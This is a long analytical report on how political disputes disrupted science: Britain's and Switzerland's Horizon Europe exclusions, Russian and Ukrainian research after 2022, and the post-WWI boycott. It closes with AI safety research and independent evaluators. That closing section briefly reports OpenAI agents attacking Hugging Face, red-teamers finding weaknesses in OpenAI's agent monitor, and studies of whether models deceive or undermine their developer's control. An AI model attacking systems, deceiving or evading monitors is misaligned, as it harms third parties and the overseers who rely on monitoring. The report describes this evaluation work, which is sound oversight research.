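The guarantee was cheap compared with association. Britain paid no contribution to Horizon Europe for 2021 to 2023, which would have cost about €7.3 billion, or a little over £6 billion, at the price it later agreed. All of the guarantee money went to teams in Britain, whereas a contribution to Horizon Europe supports grant winners in other countries too.

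### What national money could not replace

A researcher can hold an ERC grant only at a host institution in the EU or an associated country. Winners in Britain therefore had to choose between moving abroad with the grant and staying with the same amount from UKRI. *Back to the Horizon* (Cavallaro, 2023) reports that 41 of the 378 winners with British hosts moved to keep the ERC's name on their CVs. The other 337 had their ERC grants terminated.

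Research Professional News correctly described this as the loss of almost 400 prestigious grants, but Britain lost at most 41 of the researchers, or 11%, and some of them might have moved anyway. The world lost little or no scientific capacity, since those who left took their funding to laboratories elsewhere in Europe.

The 41 do not include anyone who avoided Britain altogether. A young scientist who chose Munich over Manchester because of the dispute would count as a German applicant from the start. In 2018, when Britain was still fully eligible, Germany had already overtaken it as the most popular destination among applicants for ERC Starting Grants, so the exclusion can't have been the only deterrent.

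British universities also could not coordinate consortia under the guarantee. Colleagues in the EU or associated countries had to take over projects that British researchers had planned to lead, which sometimes delayed the start. Coordinators help decide what a project studies and who joins it, so a team that can only participate has less influence even with the same budget.

Many potential partners did not want the added risk of including a British member. A project with one had two funders, with different schedules for payments and reports. The government also kept extending its funding guarantee for short periods while it negotiated, so a consortium planning several years ahead could not be sure the guarantee would last. In *Realising our potential* (2026), a report by the universities' own association, Universities UK International, one university said that established partners had not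 wanted it in their applications. The association's members named uncertainty as the main reason they had taken part less, even though the money was available.

Still, besides protecting laboratories' budgets, the guarantee kept researchers writing European proposals and helped universities keep the staff who knew the rules. In Times Higher Education's *UK researchers ‘back in the game’ for Horizon Europe funding* (2024), Christopher Smith, who led UKRI's international work, said Britain had not lost the "muscle memory" of applying. UKRI ran the scheme and had reason to praise it, but the quick recovery of individual grants after 2023 supports his claim.

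### The decline before the exclusion

British participation had been falling for years before 2021. The UK government's *Statistics on UK Participation in EU Framework Programmes, 2014-2024* puts Britain's share of funding at 16.0% in 2015, the year before the Brexit vote. It fell to 5.8% in 2023 and recovered to 9.3% in 2024, which the government describes as roughly the level at the end of Horizon 2020, the program that ran from 2014 to 2020. If 9.3% is a fair stand-in for the level just before the exclusion, the total fall of 10.2 percentage points divides as follows:

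before the exclusion: 16.0 − 9.3 = 6.7 points

during the exclusion: 9.3 − 5.8 = 3.5 points

About two-thirds of the decline therefore came while British researchers were still fully eligible. For 2021–2023, the government had to measure funding by the amounts successful applicants requested rather than by signed grants, so the second figure is less reliable. Britain's share of all eligible applicants is a better guide because the method did not change. It fell from 13.2% in 2016 to 5.4% in 2023, then rose to 7.2%, back near its level at the end of Horizon 2020. By this measure, about three-quarters of the decline came before the exclusion.

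The early fall was steepest where researchers and companies depended on partners. Between 2015 and 2020, Britain's share of consortium coordinators fell from 12.4% to 2.7%, and British companies' share of the funding for small and medium-sized companies fell from 13.5% to 4.0%.

Britain received less funding mainly because its researchers took part in fewer bids. British proposals succeeded most often in 2022, in the middle of the exclusion, when 19.6% won funding, although the success rate may have risen partly because weaker applicants gave up first.

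The timing suggests that the vote itself caused much of the fall, by making people doubt whether a British partner would still be eligible when a project started. But the statistics can't prove this, because Britain's share in 2014 and 2015 may have been unusually high and might have declined somewhat without Brexit. In any case, ending the exclusion would probably reverse only the later, smaller part of the fall.

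### The price of coming back

Britain became an associated country in Horizon Europe on January 1, 2024. Agence Europe's *A political agreement has been reached on UK’s participation in Horizon Europe* put the expected contribution at about €2.43 billion a year, plus €154 million for Copernicus, the EU's Earth observation program. In November 2024 a minister told Parliament that Britain would contribute more than £8 billion to Horizon Europe over the four years to 2027 (Parallel Parliament's *Horizon Europe* (2024)).

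The government worried about paying this much while its researchers were still rebuilding their networks, so it negotiated a partial refund. The terms are in FCDO's *Decision No 1/2023 of the Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2024), the treaty text as published by Britain's foreign ministry. In simplified form, they are

shortfall = r · C − G

refund = shortfall − 0.16 · C, if this is above zero

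where C is Britain's contribution for the year, G is the value of the competitive grants that British teams win from that year's budget, and r is the share of the program's spending that goes to competitive grants. Britain bears the first part of any shortfall, up to 16% of its contribution, and gets back the rest.

British teams won €994 million from the 2024 calls. Suppose that Britain contributed €2.43 billion that year and that competitive grants made up 90% of spending (the 90% is an invented figure). The shortfall would be 0.9 × €2.43 billion − €0.99 billion, or about €1.19 billion. Britain would bear €0.39 billion of it and get back about €0.80 billion. The real amount will differ, partly because the treaty assigns grants to budget years and the statistics assign them to calls.

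Britain gets the refund as a smaller bill two years later, so poor results in 2024 reduce the contribution for 2026. Refunds for 2026 and 2027 would fall due after Horizon Europe has ended, and Britain can collect them only by joining its successor, which has the working name FP10. "You get a voucher for FP10, rather than a cheque in the post," Martin Smith of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, told Science|Business. Britain would also have to pay more if its grants exceeded its contribution by 8% for two years running.

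British officials expect to use the clause. The science ministry's budget for EU programs was due to fall from £2.74 billion in 2025–26 to £2.12 billion a year later, partly because the guarantee was winding down and partly because the ministry assumed a refund (DSIT (2025)). The European Parliament has expressed concern about the arrangement (Evroux (2026)). The refund protects British taxpayers if the recovery is slow, but does not restore lost partnerships.

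### Individual grants and consortia

Early counts understated how much Britain won after its return. In January 2025, Science|Business reported that Britain had won only about €300 million in 2024, compared with €1 billion or more a year under Horizon 2020. But researchers had learned of the deal only in September 2023, after the deadlines for many 2024 grants had passed, and the Commission takes months to judge proposals and sign agreements. Once it had signed nearly all the grants from the 2024 calls, the total was €994 million. This nearly matches the old yearly amount in euros, but Horizon Europe is a larger program, and a 16% share of the 2024 money would have been about €1.7 billion.

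The official statistics show how unevenly Britain's share recovered.

| UK share of funding | Peak | Low | 2024 | 2024 as a percentage of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC grants | 21.9% (2015) | 12.1% (2023) | 14.4% | 66% |
| MSCA training and mobility | 23.9% (2014) | 10.6% (2022) | 14.9% | 62% |
| Consortia (second pillar) | 13.4% (2015) | 3.7% (2023) | 6.2% | 46% |
| Innovation (third pillar) | 16.2% (2015) | 2.5% (2019) | 5.1% | 31% |

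Researchers in Britain have continued to do well in competitions for individual grants. In December 2025 they won 65 of 349 ERC Consolidator Grants, for mid-career scientists, more than those in any other country, the UK government reported. In June 2026 they also came first in the Advanced Grants, for senior researchers, with 62 of 319. They won only 47 of the 421 Starting Grants announced that September, second to Germany, according to *UK-based researchers remain amongst biggest beneficiaries of Horizon’s ERC Starting Grants*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Britain's share was 19% among senior researchers but 11% among those starting out. One year's results are weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if established scientists had stayed in Britain through the exclusion while younger ones chose to begin their careers elsewhere.

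British participation in consortia has taken longer to recover. Science|Business reported in July 2025 that, according to the Russell Group of research universities, Britain was winning only 60–70% of the collaborative grants it had won before its absence. The official consortium share for 2024 was less than half its 2015 peak, though 2015 was an exceptionally good year. The consortium share grew by about two-thirds from its low point in 2024, compared with about a fifth for the ERC share, but it is still much further below its old level because it had fallen much further.

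British participation improved in 2025 and 2026 but did not fully recover. In December 2025, EU officials still saw "significant gaps" in British participation in consortia, according to the European Commission's *Specialised Committee on Participation in Union Programmes* (2025), the minutes of a joint committee. In May 2026, Universities UK International reported that early results from the 2025 calls pointed to further improvement. Britain supplied 5.6% of coordinators in the 2024 calls, about twice its share in 2020 but less than half its share in 2015.

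A researcher returning after three years away could write an ERC proposal that winter, given a good idea and a university willing to provide a laboratory. Joining a consortium was harder, because potential partners had often given the places to somebody else and the trust between members can take decades to build. Michael Levin of Imperial College London, for example, had spent almost 20 years and three successive EU programs building the collaboration behind DIAMONDS, a British-led project that developed a rapid blood test for the causes of illness with 29 research partners.

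The guarantee helped most where it kept British teams inside existing groups. In 2022, Newcastle University joined a European project to make hydrogen from dirty water, and the work led to a €4 million follow-on project in 2024. Companies have been harder to bring back. Smith pointed out that businesses are less organized than universities, so they found it harder to keep up with policy changes. Innovation is also weak partly because Britain chose to stay out of the EU fund that invests in new companies.

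### Switzerland's exclusion and return

Switzerland also lost its association in 2021, after its government broke off talks on a broader treaty with the EU. Researchers in Switzerland were worse off than those in Britain because the Commission did not treat Switzerland as a country about to associate. They could not apply for ERC grants with a Swiss host, so the Swiss National Science Foundation set up its own competitions for similar grants. A national panel chose the winners, who therefore could not tell future employers that the ERC had selected their proposals, as researchers in Britain could.

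Switzerland and the EU signed an agreement on November 10, 2025, with association backdated to January 1, so the EU could pay for grants won earlier that year (SwissCore's *Progress in EU international research & innovation*). Britain's agreement ruled out EU money from the 2021–2023 budgets, which left UKRI paying for projects from those years long after Britain had returned. Switzerland was outside for four years, compared with Britain's three, but its first full results are not yet available to show whether its consortia suffered more.

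Britain and Switzerland both lost access to Horizon Europe because of wider disputes with the EU, and both regained it when relations improved. Better research would not have prevented the loss. Colleagues across Europe supported British and Swiss researchers throughout, whereas Russian science lost many of its Western ties after 2022 because of the war in Ukraine.

### The case for a national alternative

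Some people in Britain thought the country should stay out of Horizon Europe permanently. The government had drawn up a fallback, first called Plan B and later Pioneer, to pay for international research from national funds if the talks on rejoining failed.

The financial case for such a fund is strong. Even with the refund in the example above, Britain would have paid about €1.6 billion for the €994 million that its teams won in 2024. A national fund could spend the full €1.6 billion on British researchers and on partners it chose anywhere in the world. It would also be safe from the next dispute with the EU. Britain took this course for fusion, according to Physics World. It stayed out of Euratom, the EU's nuclear research program, and funds its own strategy.

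The main weakness of a national fund is that it can't make other countries reciprocate. Britain had already replaced the EU's Erasmus+ student exchange with its own Turing scheme, which pays for students in Britain to go abroad but not for European students to come to Britain. By December 2025 the government was negotiating to rejoin Erasmus+. A national research fund would have the same problem. It could pay the British members of a consortium, but Britain would have to persuade several other governments to pay for theirs, each on its own timetable.

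In spring 2026, Universities UK International asked its members whether they would rather have an equivalent British scheme, backed by a long-term commitment, than Horizon Europe, and 89% of those who answered said no. Universities benefit more from Horizon Europe than any other British group, so they are not neutral, but most rejected even the offer of an equivalent, long-term fund. Several said they valued Horizon Europe for its partnerships, its prestige and its budgets, which are set seven years in advance. A national fund would also depend on the British Treasury, which can change funding plans faster than Brussels can.

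The financial argument is most persuasive for work that a country can do largely in its own facilities, and it probably fails for consortia. For individual grants, the guarantee was close to a national alternative, and nine out of ten ERC winners accepted it. But they had first won a European competition. If Britain had left the program for good, it would have had to create an award that researchers wanted as much as an ERC grant.

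### The next program

Britain's association with Horizon Europe ends when the program does, in 2027. The British government has budgeted about £2.2 billion a year for the first two years of the successor program, but formal talks on joining can't start until the EU has adopted the law creating it. British officials have warned their EU counterparts that a gap between the two programs would do harm.

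Access to consortia may also become more complicated. The Commission has proposed moving much of their work into four areas linked to a new European Competitiveness Fund, and Evroux says Britain might have to join that fund as well. Renda, Yeung and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Globalising FP10* that association has benefited both sides, but that the proposed program appears less open to countries outside the EU. British and German research universities jointly urged EU leaders in June 2026 to keep the program open to all "trusted partners" (Times Higher Education, *New Horizon Europe rules could ‘weaken collaboration with UK’*, 2026).

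Uncertainty about Britain's future participation was already affecting researchers in 2025, even though Britain was then a full participant and had money set aside to stay. The Russell Group's members reported that other Europeans were cautious about investing in complex partnerships with them because nobody could say whether Britain would still be eligible in 2028.

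## Russian science after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Russia lost most of its formal research ties with the West within months of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and few had recovered by the end of 2026. Britain and Switzerland, by comparison, lost access to one research program for a few years. Thousands of researchers left Russia, some because they opposed the war or feared arrest and others because isolation had made their work harder. The war did far more direct damage to Ukrainian science, but foreign institutions took in some Ukrainian researchers and paid others to keep working at home.

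### How many researchers left Russia

Nobody keeps a register of the researchers who have left, so every estimate depends on indirect evidence. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) used ORCID, a database that gives each researcher an identification number and lists their employers. The newspaper found just over 600 profiles that showed a move out of Russia since the invasion, and raised this to 1,600 because people often take a year to update their profiles. It then added 900 people who had lost a Russian job, deleted one from their profile, or named a new country without an employer. About three-quarters of the resulting 2,500 is adjustment and inference. But even at leading universities only 20% to 30% of researchers had profiles, so the true number could be much higher.

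Other studies infer researchers' moves from the addresses on their published papers. *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) assigned researchers to the country that appeared most often on their papers in Scopus, a large index of journals. It found that physics, computer science and mathematics were among the fields that lost the most researchers.

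*Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) used a broader index, OpenAlex, and counted more than 5,500 departures in 2023 alone. This figure is hard to interpret because the study's definition of a departed scholar, as printed, excludes anyone who listed a Russian address on a paper from 2014 onward. Taken literally, that excludes a physicist who published from Moscow until the invasion and then moved to Berlin. The study also found that the number of researchers it counted as publishing from Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023, but many of them may still have been in Russia and not published in 2023.

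A slower method is to trace scientists by name. BlackSeaNews' *Четверть ученых попавшего под санкции МФТИ уехала за границу* reports that T-invariant, a news outlet for academics inside and outside Russia, did this for the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT). Scientists who emigrated had better research records than those who stayed at MIPT or moved to other Russian universities.

| Method | Estimate | Whom it tends to miss |
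|---|---|---|
| ORCID profiles (Novaya Gazeta Europe) | At least 2,500 in about two years | People without a profile |
| Scopus addresses (Lovakov) | A net loss of 0.8% of active researchers a year, 2022–2024 | People who stopped publishing, or whose first paper abroad was not yet out |
| OpenAlex addresses (Ding) | Over 5,500 in 2023 | Anyone who first published after 2013, which includes most of the young |
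| Tracing named staff (BlackSeaNews) | 129 of 577 at MIPT, or 22% | Everyone outside one elite university |

Expert estimates are higher than the ORCID count. *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* (Orlova, 2026) gives a range of 6,000 to 10,000. The coordinator of a Harvard project for displaced scholars put the number at 8,000 to 12,000, according to *Displaced Russian Academics. Networks, Markets, and Survival Strategies* (Kalgin and Mashukov, 2025). About 662,700 people worked in Russian research in 2021, so even 12,000 would be less than 2% of them. Orlova, who runs T-invariant, considers the loss insignificant nationally but severe in particular laboratories at top universities, where about 30% of the staff have changed affiliation.

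Surveys are better at explaining why people left than at counting them, because nobody has a list of émigrés to sample from. One early survey of people who had gone to Armenia and Georgia included only 27 researchers. Research Professional News' *Early evidence indicates a significant increase in the number of researchers* reports that their main reason for leaving was a "difficult psychological situation", followed by the threat of political persecution.

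### Where they went and what stood in their way

Dubrovskiy (2025), in *Der Stand der Wissenschaftsfreiheit in Russland 2022–2024*, says scholars went mainly to countries that Russians can enter without a visa, such as Kazakhstan, Georgia, Armenia, Turkey and Serbia. Lovakov found that most went to established research countries such as Germany, the United States and Switzerland, although Armenia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates were becoming more important. Both may be right, because Scopus shows a scholar who moves to Yerevan as an emigrant only after they publish from an institution there, and they may have moved on or left research before then.

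Scientists leaving Russia found Western countries hard to enter and harder to stay in. Orlova writes that competition for posts is much tougher than it was for the émigrés of the 1990s, and Russians also face visa restrictions and long security checks. Those who left could also lose access to their money. Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022, so cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad. The Russian government can also freeze the accounts of people it designates as "terrorists and extremists", and by 2026 it had put 27 scientists on that list.

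Kalgin and Mashukov interviewed 21 émigrés in early 2023, mostly social scientists. One had moved to Germany, found no long-term position, and then moved to a university in Kazakhstan that offered security and higher pay. A former laboratory head complained that Western employers saw "no difference between a person from Russia and a person from Rwanda". Kalgin and Mashukov recruited interviewees through online channels for emigrants who needed support, so they probably heard more from people in difficulty than from those who had moved straight into good jobs.

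Getting a post did not always restore a scientist's standing. In many fields, a paper's first author does most of the work and its last author leads the group. Ding found that in almost every major host country, Russians abroad appeared less often as first or last author and more often in the middle. This may partly reflect larger research teams in those countries, but the pattern fits the interviews.

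In October 2026 the president of the Russian Academy of Sciences said that many émigré scientists had come back to Russia to work at a new X-ray facility near Novosibirsk, according to a state media report that gives no number (Mamonova 2026, *Глава РАН*). Meanwhile, Meduza's *Four years after Russia's wartime exodus began, another wave may be starting* (2026) describes Russians of all occupations again leaving in large numbers.

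### The severed ties

Most of the dates below come from Orlova. The first is from T-invariant's *From Boutique Research Institute to Science Strike Force*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 26, 2022 | The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended its partnership with Skoltech, the Moscow university it had helped found |
| March 2022 | The German funder DFG suspended joint projects; the EU stopped signing Horizon Europe contracts with Russian bodies and froze payments on older grants |
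| April 2022 | The EU removed Russian public bodies from projects already under way |
| May 2022 | Russian institutions lost access to the Web of Science |
| June 2022 | The White House told federal agencies to halt cooperation with Russian state-funded research institutions |
| August 2022 | The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Skoltech and MIPT |
| November 2024 | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, ended its agreement with Russia |

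The break also harmed Russia's partners. Germany switched off its telescope on a joint space observatory. Russia was supposed to launch the European Space Agency's Mars rover and land it on the planet, but the agency suspended the partnership in March 2022, six months before the planned launch. The agency then needed another rocket and a new landing platform, and postponed the mission to 2028 at the earliest.

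CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, except for a separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. Orlova's description of the decision as the end of all cooperation is too broad. The institute is legally an intergovernmental organization, although Russia hosts it and supplies most of its budget. Some scientists in Russia could keep working with CERN because the institute employed them.

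Russia cut ties too. By May 2026 it had declared at least 18 Western universities and academic bodies "undesirable", including Stanford and Yale. The list also includes Central European University and Germany's academic exchange service, according to T-invariant. Russians who work for a listed organization or send it money risk up to five years in prison. A 2025 law requires approval from the FSB, the security service, before foreigners can take part in certain kinds of research. At least 40 scientists were in detention in 2026, and 14 of them faced treason charges.

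### Missing data from the Arctic

About a third of the stations in INTERACT, the largest network of Arctic research stations, are in Russia (High North News' *Lack of Russian Data Reduces Understanding of Climate Change in the Arctic*). *Towards an increasingly biased view on Arctic change* (López-Blanco, Topp-Jørgensen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the network represents the whole Arctic with and without the Russian stations, and found it markedly less representative without them. Some of the resulting biases were as large as the changes that scientists expect from global warming by the end of the century.

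A scientist who averages the remaining stations could therefore mistake a difference between places for a change over time, or miss a real change. The study measured how well the stations represent the region, so published estimates of Arctic warming are not necessarily wrong by the same amount.

The permafrost researcher Dmitry Streletskiy told AFP that Russians have continued to take measurements but have not been sharing them (*Scientists warn missing Russian data causing Arctic climate blind spots*, 2024). He compared the Arctic to a communal apartment where nobody learns of one neighbor's leaking roof until the whole house floods. If the stations keep running and keep their records, a later agreement could make those measurements available, but it could not recover the data that joint expeditions would have collected had they taken place.

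### The turn toward China

Russian scientists were already working less with the West before 2022. Ding measured each region's share of the international partnerships of researchers who stayed in Russia. Western and Northern Europe's share fell from 40.7% in 2013 to 35.0% in 2021, or 0.7 percentage points a year, and then to 30.0% by 2023, or 2.5 points a year. Over the same decade, the share of East and Southeast Asia, mainly China, rose from 5.5% to 12.6%, and that of West and Central Asia rose from 2.4% to 6.6%.

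China's share of Russia's international papers can exaggerate a shift toward Chinese collaborators. Suppose Russians write 100 international papers, 50 with Europeans and 10 with Chinese colleagues. If the papers with Europeans fall by half and the rest stay the same, China's share rises from 10% to 13%.

Collaboration with China also saw real growth. Orlova reports that Skoltech received 22 termination notices from Western partners in 2022 and has since signed more than 15 agreements with Chinese institutions. China also offers equipment, experimental facilities and access to databases. By 2026 it was Russia's most frequent partner, with 22% of joint papers. (Ding's figure for the region is lower, partly because it covers an earlier year and excludes papers with more than 100 authors.) Collaboration has shifted east more than researchers have, since Lovakov found no significant increase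 in researchers moving to China. Work with the West also continues, and Vedomosti's *Как российская наука меняет географию публикаций в международных журналах* (2026) reports that Russians still publish in Western journals.

Orlova concludes that sanctions have mainly harmed Russia's social sciences and humanities and have not weakened its natural sciences. By 2023–2024, leading universities had closed or suspended more than 90% of their joint degree programs with Western Europe and the United States, mostly in economics, law and international relations. Ding, however, found steep declines in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science among researchers who stayed. Agreements with Chinese universities are poor evidence of how much research gets done, but Ding's data end in 2023, before much of the new cooperation with them could have produced papers.

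### What the boycott after the First World War cost

Cutting off a country's scientists has a well-studied precedent. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel Prize winners in science, published a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. After the war, scientists from 12 Allied countries founded a council that excluded Germany and its allies from international science. The council kept German scientists out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of those held in 1925, and ended the boycott in June 1926.

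Iaria and colleagues used library stamps at Harvard to measure how long foreign journals took to arrive. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days before World War I, 500 days in 1917, and still 100 days in the early 1920s. The share of scientists' references that went to recent enemy research fell by about 85%. References to the enemy's prewar work did not fall disproportionately, so the scientists were probably unaware of the new research rather than refusing to cite it.

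The economists measured the harm by comparing researchers who had relied on the other camp's best work, such as American biochemists, with those who had relied on their own country's, such as American biologists. The results imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Output fell most among the most productive scientists. Researchers who had relied on foreign work also produced less research that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer ideas that later appeared in patents.

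Both camps lost access to research they needed, but the study covers the war and the boycott together, so it does not isolate the effect of the boycott. The West's loss today is probably smaller, because Russia is nowhere near as central to modern science as Germany was before the war, when German scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Papers can also be shared instantly now. The Russian Academy of Sciences estimated that Russia had lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription-based research, but its scientists can still read open-access papers and preprints. Conferences, shared instruments and field sites are harder to replace, which is why the Arctic data matter so much.

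### Cutting institutional ties while keeping individual ones

Many people who wanted to avoid repeating the boycott favored the compromise of ending agreements with Russian institutions but letting scientists keep working with individual Russians. State institutions control the money and equipment, and some serve the military. The US Commerce Department had put the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) on a sanctions list in November 2021, before the full-scale invasion (T-invariant, *Scientific Front*, 2026). Several dozen university rectors signed a letter supporting the war, while more than 9,000 scientists signed one opposing it. A ban on all Russians would have punished many of the scientists who took risks to oppose the war.

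Ties with Russian institutions and ties with individual scientists are hard to separate in practice. Orlova notes that scientists at a sanctioned institute lose foreign equipment and software and the right to publish with Western colleagues. T-invariant's *Situation of Russian scientists* (2022) describes a March 2022 survey whose respondents already felt that sanctions hit supporters and opponents of the invasion alike. Experimentalists cannot manage with email and preprints, as theorists can, because they need an institution. Individual contact can also endanger the Russian partner, because the FSB now watches foreign ties closely.

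Some exiled Russian scholars want to keep more contact with Russian institutions. In Times Higher Education's *Exiled Russian scholar*, one argues for staying in touch even with universities that endorsed the war, because older academics may have kept quiet to save their institutions. Many Ukrainian scientists want tighter restrictions instead. LB.ua's *Відправити в бан. Як змусити російську науку платити за війну* (2026) describes their campaign and their frustration with colleagues who say that science is above politics.

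Orlova recommends sanctions on people and institutions that contribute directly to the war, together with easier migration for scientists who want to leave. This seems the most defensible position because it targets the most harmful research and spares the sociologists and climate scientists whose isolation deprives other countries of information about Russia. Its weakness is that the same institute can do both military and civilian research. MIPT has combined basic physics with military projects since its founding, according to Meduza's *Military research has isolated one of Russia's leading technical universities internationally* (2026).

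### Ukrainian scientists abroad and at home

Estimates of how many Ukrainian scientists fled vary even more than those for Russia. *Ukrainian contribution to particle physics* (2025) reports that 5.5% moved abroad and 6.3% moved within the country. The two groups total 10,429 people, which implies that just under 5,000 went abroad. A survey by the economist Gaétan de Rassenfosse and colleagues estimated that about 18% had left (Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over*), or roughly 16,000 people if the workforce was the same size. But *Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility* (2026) found only 782 scholars in Scopus who moved abroad in 2022–2023, compared with 618 in the previous two years.

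Much of this gap probably comes from people who fled but kept their Ukrainian jobs. Nearly 30% of Ukrainian scientists had to work remotely, and someone teaching Kharkiv students from Warsaw may still publish under a Kharkiv address. Others added a foreign affiliation. *The publication activity and migration trends of Ukrainian scientists* (2024) found that, in a small group of productive authors in the social sciences and humanities, 11 (23%) listed a foreign institution alongside their Ukrainian one. A second affiliation can bring library access, colleagues and sometimes pay without requiring a scientist to give up a post at home, but it does not show where the person lives.

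Ukrainians had much better access to organized help than Russians. Britain's £13 million Researchers at Risk fellowship was open only to Ukrainians and had sponsored 170 of them by November 2023 (The Moscow Times, *In search of sanctuary*, 2023). By the summer of 2023, Scholars at Risk had helped about 200 Russians leave, and the Humboldt Foundation had arranged sponsorship for six Russians (The Star, *Russian scientists can't decide whether to flee or adapt as war rages*, 2023).

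Such fellowships usually place a newcomer in someone else's research group. Ding suggests this helps explain why Ukrainians in Germany, Britain and most other large host countries increasingly appeared as middle authors. In Armenia and Slovenia, where research communities are small, they became lead authors relatively quickly.

Grants to scientists who stayed in Ukraine were especially important because most men of military age could not leave. The Simons Foundation paid salaries, and the European EURIZON project supported people continuing their research there. Foreign grants had also kept Russian scientists at work in the 1990s, but those scientists did not have to work under bombardment. Salaries can keep scientists in the profession but can't repair laboratories, and the war had damaged 1,443 buildings at 177 scientific institutions. At least 1,518 scientists had volunteered for military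 service, and national spending on research and development fell by 38.5% in 2022.

Ukrainian science also became more closely tied to Europe. Among researchers who stayed, Western and Northern Europe's share of international partnerships rose from 18.7% in 2021 to 30.6% in 2023. Russia, which had been the leading partner of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, dropped to ninth.

Recruitment of young scientists may take longer to recover. *Ukrainian Wartime Astronomy and its Prospects* (2025) reports that the number of young scientists at Ukraine's astronomical institutions fell by 41% between 2020 and 2025. Only 40 of the Ukrainian Astronomical Association's 300 members were early in their careers.

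## What the historical cases imply for AI safety research

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later. Researchers outside the United States lost access to systems they needed to study, though nobody lost a post or a grant. AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems behave as intended and to measure and limit their dangers. Like other sciences, it needs skilled people, money and computing power, but some of it also needs models that only a few companies have.

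### Who does the work and who pays

In September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time at organizations known for AI safety. Around 620 were in 68 technical groups, and 490 worked on policy and governance at 45 organizations, some of which also had technical teams. These estimates probably miss many people, especially in universities and in China, though they also include some who mainly study other subjects. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, it would reach roughly 750 by September 2026. Many more people contribute part-time. Major machine-learning conferences accepted more than 100 times as many AI safety papers in 2026 as in 2019.

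By this count the whole field was smaller than the 1,639 scholars Germany had dismissed by the end of 1936. It is also concentrated in a few places, mainly London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute had about 75 people in the 2025 count, while its US equivalent had only about ten. Anthropic had about 40 technical safety researchers.

AI companies pay for their own safety teams, governments pay for the testing institutes, and charities pay for much of the rest. METR, a California nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, relies mainly on donations. It secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates. It takes no money from AI companies but uses their models heavily for free. The British institute also funds METR, so a cut to the British budget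 could affect its work.

### What could move

AI safety researchers could move much as the scholars of the 1930s did, if they had visas and somewhere to work. A few skilled people can do a lot in this field. In 2026, one employee each from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Newcomers would probably displace fewer local researchers than the Soviet mathematicians did, because AI companies can create jobs, as American chemical companies could.

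Written methods and test software are as easy to copy as the environmental data that volunteers saved in 2017, but these tools are useful only to people who know how to run them and interpret the results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

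Computing power is most like the laboratory equipment that an insurer can replace. Researchers can rent it in many countries, so the loss is mainly financial. But an evaluator that loses free use of a company's models might suddenly need much more money to do the same work.

### Access to unreleased models

A researcher anywhere can usually pay to use a released model, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this access because testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behavior, gives the example of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face in 2026, a problem that arose long before release. Some dangers also depend on how a company supervises the models it uses internally, and outsiders can't learn this from the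 released product.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. They work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools, and METR publishes the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company therefore lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

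METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions. In contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, generally had no unexplained redactions that mattered to its conclusions. METR may have had to accept more secrecy in return for seeing more, though two reports on different subjects are weak evidence of a trend.

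OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with the research organizations METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Six Apollo employees will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

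Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but concluded that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September.

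An evaluator who moves to another country keeps much of their skill but loses this access. The closest historical parallel is the Montreal Laboratory after the Americans restricted what they shared with it. The company can also end the access of evaluators who stay. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

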